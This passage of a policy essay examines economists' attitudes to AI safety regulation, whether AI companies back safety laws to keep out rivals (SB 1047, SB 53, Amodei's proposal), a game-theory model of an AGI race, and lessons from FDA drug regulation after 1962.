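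The conservative lecturers had more to say about policy. Armen Alchian asked the judges to imagine a capsule that would clean all the air in Los Angeles when someone crushed it. He would refuse to crush it, because cleaner air would raise rents in poor neighbourhoods by $20 a month, and tenants already used to the smog would lose their discount. The example is a clever illustration of how a benefit can end up with landlords, but it leaves out the value of healthier lungs. A judge could come away better at spotting a rule's hidden costs than at estimating its benefits.

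A general distrust of government does not easily explain the effect on sentencing, because judges who had become more suspicious of environmental officials also became more willing to use the state's power to imprison people. The course taught Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which a criminal weighs the length of a sentence by the chance of getting caught. On that theory, a one in ten chance of ten years in prison deters about as well as a one in five chance of five years, and it requires fewer police. The judges seem to have absorbed their teachers' particular conclusions, which favoured punishment and disfavoured regulation.

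Teaching can also make students more sceptical of free markets. Ash and colleagues describe research by Cantoni and others on a reform of the Chinese school curriculum that had this effect, as the government had intended. Some basic tools of economics can support safety rules. Economists who study accident law weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected harm, and for a catastrophe that comparison could justify a very expensive precaution.

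### From judges to economists

Economists study economics for years, not weeks as the judges did, and much of that time goes on market failure. Their training might therefore shift their views further than it shifted the judges' views, or in the opposite direction. Economists also chose the subject, and Ash and colleagues cite research showing that even beginning economics students hold different views from other students. Some of the gap between economists and everyone else must therefore exist before their training starts.

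Fisman and colleagues, whose results the 2019 draft summarises, avoided the problem of self-selection by studying law students who had been assigned to professors at random. Students whose professor held an economics doctorate behaved less generously in laboratory games one and three years later. This supports the idea that economists' teaching changes people, but generosity in a game is very different from an opinion about licensing AI models.

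The University of Chicago's business school regularly polls a panel of leading American economists. In the poll's early years, answers did not tend to cluster by the university where panelists earned their doctorates, as they should have if graduate training gave economists a fixed set of opinions. Panelists nearly all agreed on questions with a large body of research behind them, and differed more on questions with little. AI safety rules have almost no track record to study, so economists' opinions about them probably depend more on general expectations than their opinions about tariffs do.

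### Most economists favour safety regulation

In 2003 Daniel Klein and Charlotta Stern sent 1,000 American members of the American Economic Association a questionnaire about 18 kinds of government intervention, and 264 replied. Most supported safety regulation, according to the summary the philosopher Stephen Hicks reprints in *Economists' policy views and voting behavior*. They also favoured gun control, redistribution and public schooling. They opposed tariffs, state ownership of businesses and tighter limits on immigration, and were split over the minimum wage. Among respondents, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 2.5 to 1.

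Klein and Stern wrote that only about 8% of the economists they surveyed qualified as supporters of free-market principles, and fewer than 3% as strong supporters, in a passage quoted in Mankiw's *Are all economists free-market purists?* (2006). The libertarian site Mises Wire, in *economists — 2.7% Libertarian*, expressed weary amazement that most respondents backed workplace safety rules and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their support for the FDA is striking because the agency requires the kind of pre-release approval that Bourne and Cochrane warned against for AI.

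Almost three-quarters of the economists who received the questionnaire did not answer it, but including them would probably not reveal a free-market majority. Even if 20% of the nonrespondents supported free-market principles, the share in the whole sample would be about 17%. The survey's age is a bigger problem. Respondents in 2003 were judging agencies that had existed for decades, and an economist can support the FDA without wanting a similar agency for a technology that changes every few months.

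Economists like markets more than other academics do. Klein and Stern called them "free-market compared to other social scientists", as Bryan Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Surveying on the Cheap*, but added that nobody knew how economists compared with ordinary Americans. Caplan offered to find out by filling in the questionnaire himself while pretending to be an average American.

Economics training does not leave most economists opposed to safety rules. They tend to distrust regulation that restricts trade and competition, and to accept regulation that deals with physical danger. An economist could fairly put AI rules meant to prevent a catastrophe in either group, so a poll of economists about such rules would be more useful than this evidence.

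### The profession and its free-market wing

Many of the economists and writers who warn against AI safety rules, including Cowen, Caplan, Cochrane and McLaughlin, work at George Mason University, the Hoover Institution or Cato. These places attract people who already distrust government. In *How free market are economists?*, Cowen (2007) wrote that real dissent within economics often comes from the free-market side, which would make this group dissenters rather than representatives of the profession. Marginal Revolution (2007), the blog Cowen runs with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, used Klein and Stern's results to reject the claim that mainstream economists think regulation is always bad.

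A small group can still dominate a debate. If 8% of economists each write about AI rules ten times as often as each of the others, they will produce almost half of what economists publish on the subject. A reader could easily conclude that the profession is evenly divided.

Manne's course came out of the same wing of the profession. The centre that ran it moved from Miami to Emory University and then to George Mason, where Naidu and his co-authors got the attendance records, as The Intercept (2018) reported. The findings on judges are therefore better evidence of the effect of being taught by this wing than of the effect of an ordinary economics degree.

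Economists' politics also show up in their writing. Naidu, Zubin Jelveh and Bruce Kogut used economists' political donations to classify economic writing as conservative or liberal. According to Ash and colleagues, that work consistently classifies the *Journal of Law and Economics* as right-wing. The journal published Stigler and Friedland's study of electricity prices and Demsetz's attack on the nirvana approach, so much of the classic case against regulators appeared in a journal with a recognisable political slant. That slant is a reason to check the results against work by people with other politics, but it isn't evidence about whether electricity regulation lowered prices in the 1920s and 1930s.

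### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released "We Must Act Now", a statement on AI and the economy that gave economists a chance to take a public position. More than 200 people had signed by its release, including 16 Nobel laureates according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and 15 according to Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026). Two days later there were close to 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

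The signers held a wide range of political views. They included Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz, Jason Furman, Cowen, the conservative historian Niall Ferguson, and Alex Tabarrok (not Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote *AI Regulation is Unsafe*). Several signers were from AI companies, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief.

The four-sentence statement predicts that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of this change and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. It proposes no particular law. The only danger it names is "large-scale job displacement", and it does not mention engineered viruses, loss of control or extinction.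 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI who has warned for years that it could destroy humanity, also signed, but he too gave an economic reason. In comments carried by ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), he worried that market forces would leave most citizens behind.

A signature is therefore weak evidence of what an economist thinks about AI safety rules. Bourne pointed out on the Cato Institute podcast that at least two signers wanted developers to convince a regulator that a model was safe before releasing it. Cowen was still arguing for light regulation three months after he signed. EconoTimes reported that he based this on a broader belief that much of the American economy becomes overregulated, and that he offered no data.

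People also had different reasons for refusing to sign. Cochrane objected to officials steering a technology they did not understand. The economics writer Noah Smith did not want to endorse unspecified policies. He thought it impossible to predict which inventions would replace workers and which would help them, but in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* he also called AI "a very severe security threat" and said that people must act on it. Smith may well be closer to the advocates of safety rules than some signatories are.

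Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's friend and co-author, liked most of the open letter but disagreed with its last line. In geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objected to building guardrails before anyone knew what AI would do, and suggested building the capacity to respond quickly instead. He was surprised that the signers wanted to steer AI, since economists and business leaders tend to be "more of a laissez-faire crowd". Klein and Stern's respondents fit that description on tariffs but not on workplace safety.

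Kling (2026), in *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, advised readers to lower their respect a little for every economist who had signed, and was baffled that Cowen had. Arnold Kling and Paul Krugman earned their doctorates in the same department at MIT, within a few years of each other. They disagreed despite their similar training, as did Cowen and Cochrane despite their shared distrust of regulators.

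The quarrel was partly about what "steer" meant. Daron Acemoglu had insisted on changes to the text before he would sign, and said that steering AI must be "a first priority". On 15 July, Cowen asked him whether a regulator should review each company's use of AI and approve it only if it helps workers. Acemoglu replied "Absolutely not" in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). He wanted to change what technology companies aspire to, with public policy in a supporting role. This is much milder than the government control that Henderson had taken "steer" to mean.

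The two signers still disagreed about other kinds of regulation. Acemoglu wants rules on the algorithms that social media companies use to choose what people see, and argues that these would not limit free speech because people could still say anything they liked. Cowen replied that printing presses had spread Marx and Lenin, with far worse results, and nobody concludes that governments should restrict publishers. They also disagreed about whether AI will concentrate power. Cowen thought that cheap open models made this very unlikely, while Acemoglu, using a number he said he had made up, put the probability of the benign outcome at about 30%.

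### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if training explained all of economists' distrust of regulation, the distrust could still be correct. Medical students learn from their teachers that germs cause disease, and nobody doubts the theory for that reason. Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy.

The origin of economists' distrust of regulation affects how much their opinions should sway other people. Suppose someone thinks a proposed AI rule has a 50% chance of backfiring, and then hears an economist predict that it will. If economists would predict this 90% of the time whether or not the rule would backfire, the prediction carries no information and the chance stays at 50%. If they would predict it for 90% of rules that backfire but only 30% of rules that don't, the chance rises to 75%. Habitual distrust therefore makes economists' warnings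 less informative, but it does not make them evidence that a rule is safe. If ten economists repeat a warning they all learned from the same teachers, it should count for little more than a warning from one of them.

The same reasoning applies to people who fear an AI catastrophe, many of whom know one another and have read the same books and blogs. Their fears may also be right, but the number of their friends who agree is poor evidence that they are.

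Baye and Wright found in 2011 that judges with economics training were less likely to have their antitrust decisions appealed, which is one hint that Manne's course made judges better at their job. Those decisions may have been sounder, or the losing parties may have expected the higher courts, where economic reasoning had also taken hold, to uphold them. The votes against environmental and labour agencies are even harder to interpret. An agency that exceeds its powers should lose, so a 10-point shift could mean that the judges had learned to catch more overreach or that they had started to strike down more good rules.

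## Whether AI companies seek safety rules to keep out rivals

Economists often warn that the largest AI companies want safety rules to shut out competitors. People can test this claim without settling how dangerous AI is, because companies take public positions on bills, lobby over the details and donate to political campaigns.

### The case for suspicion

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate Judiciary Committee for an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke their licences. Yandle applied his "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to the request in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He saw Altman as a Baptist because Altman made a moral appeal to protect people, and as a potential bootlegger because OpenAI was early in the market and could help write the standards everyone else would have to meet. Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation too, and Microsoft's president,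 Brad Smith, compared an AI licence to a driving licence. Yandle did not claim to know Altman's motives and allowed that they might be altruistic.

Yandle mainly feared a permanent partnership between companies and officials. Under older kinds of regulation, he argued, an agency sets limits and companies compete within them. Newer schemes use "sandboxes", in which companies try out products alongside regulators and advisers. Companies in a sandbox could learn what their competitors were building, and would have less reason to develop anything radically new. If he is right, a law with a fixed test is less prone to this problem than a standing forum for negotiation.

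The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that competition may lead big AI developers to seek laws that raise their rivals' costs. By its account, the technical lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and the price of a given quality of AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023. Sincere safety campaigners make it easier to lobby for such laws, because a company that repeats their arguments looks less selfish. The institute adds that some companies may simply want to avoid harsher laws. The motive it describes is plausible, but it gives no example of an AI developer that has obtained a rule that raises its rivals' costs.

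Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on Metcalf for three features that make the industry vulnerable: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for help, and most of the experts work for the companies. These features give large companies influence over the rules, but the companies could use that influence to weaken the rules as easily as to turn them against competitors.

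### What the theory predicts

Suppose a leading developer loses $300 million a year in profit to small competitors, and a new rule would cost every developer $100 million a year. If the small companies can't afford this and close, the leader gains $300 million a year and pays $100 million, for a net gain of $200 million. If the rule exempts small companies, the leader pays $100 million a year and gains nothing.

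A leading company that wants to keep out rivals should therefore support rules with high fixed costs and oppose exemptions for small firms. Once the rules take effect, its market share should grow. According to Reason, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in 2018 that a larger company has the resources to follow more rules, while a small one just getting started might struggle.

### Who fought California's first bill

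The best-documented test is SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models take steps to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, according to Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill. Elon Musk's xAI supported it. Anthropic hesitated over an early version but supported the bill after legislators took its suggestions into account.

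Alexander wrote that the opposition of three of the biggest AI companies to the bill proved the capture theorists "exactly wrong". Their opposition is strong evidence that this bill was not a plot by big companies, but weaker evidence against the broader theory. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it imposed costs on the leading developers without protecting them from small ones. Even a company that wanted regulation to shut out competitors would oppose such a bill. OpenAI's record is consistent with this explanation, since it asked for licences in 2023 and then fought a bill that required none. But its record is also consistent with a company praising regulation at hearings and resisting actual bills.

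The prediction about exemptions fits the evidence less well. Opponents of SB 1047 wanted guarantees that it would apply only to companies that could afford to comply, and its supporters gladly provided them. Newsom then said in his veto message that the bill was wrong to focus on the largest models. If the big developers had wanted to burden small ones, this was an obvious time to say so, but Alexander knew of nobody besides Newsom who opposed the bill for being too easy on small models.

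Some of the bill's supporters had other aims, though most of them were outside the AI industry. One co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, wanted a publicly owned computing cluster for academics and others, which the bill included. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members fear that AI will copy their voices and take their work, also backed the bill. Ball noted that some of the actors who supported it dismissed the risk of catastrophe altogether. This fits his warning that the professions AI threatens would try to use AI regulation for their own ends.

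The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. Investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Alexander, who had supported the bill, guessed that Newsom vetoed it to please wealthy technology donors, one of whom had helped him survive a recall vote in 2021. If he was right, this was a case of industry capture that prevented a safety rule.

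### SB 53, the RAISE Act and campaign money

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already made similar commitments to federal or European authorities.

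Most leading developers were already publishing safety plans, so the law cost them little. In an interview for Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), a former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up. This is a mild form of raising rivals' costs, and it may explain some of Anthropic's support. But the revenue threshold spares start-ups, so only other large companies would have to catch up.

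Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after changes that brought it closer to SB 53. By then the bill was opposed by Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million and prefers a light national framework to state laws. Its first backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it chose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, less than a fifth of what Leading the Future started with, to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

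Industry money has therefore mostly gone towards preventing strict rules. Ball wrote in 2025 that technology companies had been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory protection from competitors in recent decades, although the largest had often used existing regulations to their advantage. Anthropic has supported safety laws more consistently than any other leading AI developer, so its behaviour is the best test of whether a company is seeking protection from rivals.

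### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and at the end of November he followed it with principles for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of AI depends on how developers build it, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

Reason sets out the proposal's five parts. Developers would assess the risks of every new frontier model they train or use internally and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. The law would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and to control how fast AI capabilities advance across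 the industry. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei did not define an unacceptable risk but wanted a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Tosin Akintola of Reason called the framework "anticompetitive". The framework fits the prediction about fixed costs, since embedded evaluators and compulsory tests would be expensive for a company of any size. Anthropic also has more to gain than most from a limit on the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Like the growth limits in the SAFE AI Act, a cap on everyone's rate of progress could make it very hard for rivals to catch up.

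The proposal's treatment of small companies is harder to judge. In October the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. He has a point about fixed thresholds, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. If a training run of that size costs $10 million today and computing costs keep falling by about 30% a year, the same run will cost less than $2 million in five years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. Congress could raise the threshold as costs fall, or base it on revenue instead, as California did. If Anthropic opposed such a change,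 that would be real evidence that it wanted to burden small rivals.

Other parts of the proposal look like a poor way to seek profit. The Trump administration had recently barred Anthropic from defence work and forced it to suspend access to its newest models, and Amodei was now offering the government a permanent power to stop his company's releases. Akintola took this as proof that Amodei has a short memory. The offer is also a large risk for a company that only wanted protection from competitors, since the government could use the power against Anthropic first.

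If the plan mainly locked in Anthropic's lead, rival companies should have objected, but Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. They may have hoped that the largest developers could jointly keep out everyone else, or they may have wanted relief from the race themselves. Praising the essay also did not commit them to any specific rules. By December, when Amodei was asking Congress for such rules, Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

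It is too early to say whether companies gain market share from the rules they support. SB 1047 never became law, and SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. According to Karpf, Anthropic was beating OpenAI by September, but both companies must obey SB 53, so the law does not easily explain why one overtook the other.

### Why rivals in a race might all want limits

A company can also want rules because competition forces it to take risks it would rather avoid. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes its system less likely to cause a catastrophe, but also makes the company less likely to finish first. Only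 the winner gets the prize, while a catastrophe caused by any company hurts them all.

In a simplified example with two companies, A and B, winning without a catastrophe is worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe costs each company $100 billion. The winner's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company was careful and a 15% chance if it rushed. If both companies are careful or both rush, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time. The table gives each company's average result in billions of dollars.

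| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 42.5, B 42.5 | A 6, B 55 |
| A rushes | A 55, B 6 | A 27.5, B 27.5 |

When both are careful, each has a 47.5% chance of winning safely, worth $47.5 billion on average, and an expected loss of $5 billion from catastrophe, for a net of $42.5 billion. But A always does better by rushing. If B is careful, rushing raises A's result from $42.5 billion to $55 billion, and if B rushes, it raises A's result from $6 billion to $27.5 billion. B faces the same choice, so both rush and each ends up with $27.5 billion.

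A law that made both companies careful would be worth $15 billion to each. It would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to 5% without giving either company more market share. Neither company can get this result on its own, because if it slowed down, the other would probably win.

In the model, each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more competitors enter, which makes the race more dangerous. Suppose ten equal companies race and the chance of a catastrophe rises to 25%. Each company has a 7.5% chance of winning safely, which is worth $7.5 billion on average, and an expected loss of $25 billion from a catastrophe, for a net expected loss of $17.5 billion. All ten would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that quits gives up its chance of winning and still faces the danger from the other nine. If that danger stays at 25%, quitting leaves it with an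 expected loss of $25 billion, so it keeps racing. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find a critical number of companies above which they all race even though they would all be better off if none did.

Under the model, an executive could sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology. In a summary from the University of Chicago (2026), Bueno de Mesquita said that companies may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Such a motive makes sense, but that does not show that Amodei or Altman has it. A company that expects no catastrophe, or does not believe it would suffer from one, has no such reason to want limits.

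The racing and capture explanations differ on which rivals a company would want the law to bind. A company that wants relief from a race needs the law to bind its strongest competitors and has little reason to care about a start-up that could never build AGI, whereas a company that wants protection from competition should care about the start-up too. Anthropic's support for SB 53, which has a revenue threshold, therefore fits the racing explanation better. The draft bill that Sacks described is ambiguous evidence, because its threshold would exclude small companies at first and include more of them later.

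The two motives can also lead to the same rule. Since a race with fewer companies is safer in the model, a law that drove some companies out could both raise prices and reduce the risk of catastrophe. But in the model, giving each company more resources makes AGI more dangerous if many companies are racing, and can make it safer if there are few. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded race but increase it in a race between two or three companies.

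### Capture through weak rules

Many researchers who study industry influence on AI policy worry that companies will make the rules too weak, not too strict. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, mostly Americans from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked the experts what companies wanted from AI policy, then showed them a list of ways to influence it and asked which ones companies were using.

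A majority feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three mentioned companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One said that AI companies had yet to commercialise their products successfully, so creating barriers to competition was not currently a goal. The other, an economist at a think tank, said that the worry about regulation keeping out newcomers makes no sense when training a single model can cost a billion dollars. If a law added $50 million to the cost of training a $1 billion model, the total would rise by 5%, which would rarely stop a company that could raise the first billion. The economist's point holds for competition between leading developers, but not for a small company that adapts someone else's model for $2 million.

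In 15 of the interviews, experts said that companies influence policy by shaping which problems politicians discuss, for example by presenting AI as a race with China that the US would lose if it regulated. In 13 they mentioned direct lobbying, and in 10 they mentioned funding academic research. In nine they said that companies control what officials know, often by withholding information about their models. The article also reports that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. But most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

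We can't tell from seventeen interviews how common any of this is, especially since some of the experts were recruited through the researchers' contacts. The interviews also predate the fight over SB 1047, but most of the largest companies then sided against having a law, much as the experts had feared.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety research to hold off regulation. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that people reduce the burden of a law either by avoiding it or by changing it. Encryption can help a company avoid a law. A company that can't read its users' messages, for instance, doesn't have to pay to search them when the police ask. Tests for dangerous capabilities can help a company change the law, because they support the claim that voluntary standards are enough.

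Yew and Judge's examples include Anthropic's response to SB 1047, in which Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of AI testing was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had also described such tests as nascent in 2023 and suggested that governments focus on improving them. These companies do much of the testing themselves, so they strongly influence when it counts as mature. Delay can also give a growing industry time to gain political power. But the tests were immature in 2024, and a cautious official with no ties to the industry might have given the same advice. Yew and Judge list ways companies could use these technologies but do not measure how often the tactic succeeds. They also stress that the technologies may still protect people.

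Anthropic's recent behaviour somewhat supports the concern about information. On 5 November 2026 the research group METR published an assessment of the company's AI development. According to Reason, METR noted that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic may have been protecting trade secrets or security, but outside readers could not check the conclusions. The evaluators Amodei wants inside every company would be of little use to the public if the company decided what they could publish.

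In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked directly for a kind of capture that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner had described, in which companies can gain an advantage by burying regulators in technical information. They collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments and mass campaigns. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared its output with 101 comments they had annotated by hand.

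Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and campaign groups and other civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited laws and court cases at more than three times the rate of individual companies, so some of the industry's detailed arguments may reach officials through them. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of capture through public comments alone. They did not measure whether the comments changed any rule, and a company that can meet privately with the agency may not bother to write a long comment.

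The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* covers more channels but is a weaker test. The lab's researchers defined 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 examples in 100 articles about the European AI Act and three international AI summits. Articles about political fights are likely to mention lobbying, so the count is better evidence of the variety of tactics than of their effect.

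### Why a profitable rule can still be useful

There is limited evidence that AI companies seek safety rules to keep out rivals. Some industry leaders have asked for rules with high fixed costs, but OpenAI fought the first serious bill. There is little sign that leading developers have opposed exemptions for small firms, and there is no good evidence yet on market share. Companies have more often tried to weaken or prevent rules, with Anthropic the main exception. Olson's logic would also predict this resistance when a law puts large costs on a few firms and spreads its benefits across everyone else.

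Even a company that wants a rule purely for profit may be asking for a good one. Suppose compulsory testing drives out small developers, raises the leading company's profit by $2 billion a year and costs the rest of the country $3 billion, for a net cost of $1 billion before counting any safety benefit. If the tests also cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point, they prevent $5 billion of expected harm and are worth having. If they cut it by only a twentieth of a point, they prevent $500 million, and the country would be $500 million better off without them. The leading company gains the same $2 billion in both cases, so its profit doesn't show how well the tests work.

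Legislators can use the profit to find the clauses that need attention. They could keep the tests while raising the threshold for small firms, or stop the leading company from writing the standards. Removing the company's advantage this way would save much of the $3 billion without necessarily reducing safety. A company's opposition to a rule should be interpreted just as carefully, because the company may fight a useless rule as hard as one that would prevent a disaster.

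The R Street Institute writes that AI safety laws create opportunities for capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". That is true of the companies' incentives. But the institute recommends private governance over public regulation without estimating the risks, and Yandle does not estimate them either.

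## What past safety regulation shows

The record of earlier safety rules is better evidence of whether such rules work than companies' motives for supporting or opposing them. Sceptics such as Cochrane mostly cite cases where regulation seems to have cost a lot, including medicines, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Economists have studied the regulation of medicines and cars especially closely.

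### Two mistakes a drug regulator can make

A regulator that must approve a product before anyone sells it can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a harmful or useless product, which statisticians call a Type I error, or block a good one, a Type II error. An agency that rejected every drug application would never approve a bad drug, but it would block every good one. For a given amount of evidence, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other.

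Until 1962, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to block the drug's sale. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in babies in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market because its maker had not tested it properly. But Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), reports that 1,200 American doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, and ten babies were born with deformities.

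Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. They also required companies to prove that a drug worked, removed the time limit, and gave the FDA control over tests on people. In the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide even under the new law. They blame the law for "six decades of lost lives" because, they say, it led companies to develop fewer good drugs. They may be right about approval, but the American victims took the drug in loosely run experiments, which the amendments addressed by requiring the FDA's permission for human tests and the participants' consent.

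### Peltzman's study of the 1962 amendments

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the classic attempt to measure the harm done by the amendments. Companies introduced about 41 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced under the old law, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year for the years after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

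Peltzman's model is fitted to only 15 annual figures. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted, and FDA officials later cited this drop against him. His model does account for the drop, but a model fitted to so few years can match the past well and still forecast badly. His comparison with Britain is more convincing. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

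Losing 25 drugs a year would matter little if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, sales of new drugs should have fallen once doctors had tried them. Sales hardly fell. Drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had an average of 8.3% of their markets a year after they appeared and the same share three years later, though their prices fell slightly relative to those of older drugs.

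He then valued the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. He estimated that one year's new drugs gave buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the amendments and $9.9 million a year afterwards. A permanent loss of $42 million a year is worth $420 million today at a 10% discount rate. After some adjustments, Peltzman put the loss at $300 million to $400 million for each year's new drugs, and added $50 million for weaker price competition. He estimated the offsetting savings on ineffective drugs at $100 million to $150 million at most, and less than half that if doctors learn from experience. He concluded that, overall, the amendments cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year.

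One of Peltzman's own checks is more favorable to the FDA than his conclusion. Judging by the American Medical Association's published evaluations, 16 of 80 new drugs (20%) from 1960 to 1962 were unproven or no better than an alternative, compared with 9 of 94 (about 10%) from 1964 to 1970. Peltzman did not consider this firm evidence, because chance alone would produce such a difference about 7% of the time. He also calculated that even eliminating all the waste on such drugs would not have made up for the good drugs that patients lost.

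The 1973 article leaves out safety, but in a companion study Peltzman compared the harm from an occasional drug disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major cures. He suggested that people would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of such disasters for faster progress. Seidman calls that analysis "highly speculative" because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented. Still, Peltzman did weigh rare disasters against the drawbacks of preventing them, which Cochrane, Cowen and Maxwell Tabarrok do not do for AI.

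### The FDA's reply

Peltzman's findings got a hostile reception at Senate hearings in 1973. According to Seidman, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that British patients could get and Americans could not. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but said he was not a pharmacologist and his argument did not depend on a list. He added that some of the missing drugs did not exist anywhere, because the law had discouraged companies from developing them. Nelson replied that in that case the study was useless.

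Nelson made a better point about Peltzman's measure of value. Doctors choose drugs but don't pay for them, and often rely on the manufacturer for information, so a useless drug can keep selling for years. The FDA's witnesses objected to putting a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. They then said the benefits of regulation far outweighed its risks, but they measured neither.

The FDA soon accepted some of the criticism. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that Britain had gained more from getting new drugs early than it had lost through side effects. The FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one official who distrusted drug companies could block them. The agency began to remove such bottlenecks, and in 1974 the head of its drug bureau retracted its earlier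 denials of a lag. Wardell testified that year that the agency had improved markedly. But one of the drugs, practolol, damaged patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt also supplied evidence for the theory that officials fear visible mistakes more than invisible ones. He could not find a single congressional hearing about a failure to approve a drug, but Congress had held so many to criticise drug approvals that the agency hadn't tried to count them.

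### When the drug regulator is too strict, and when too lax

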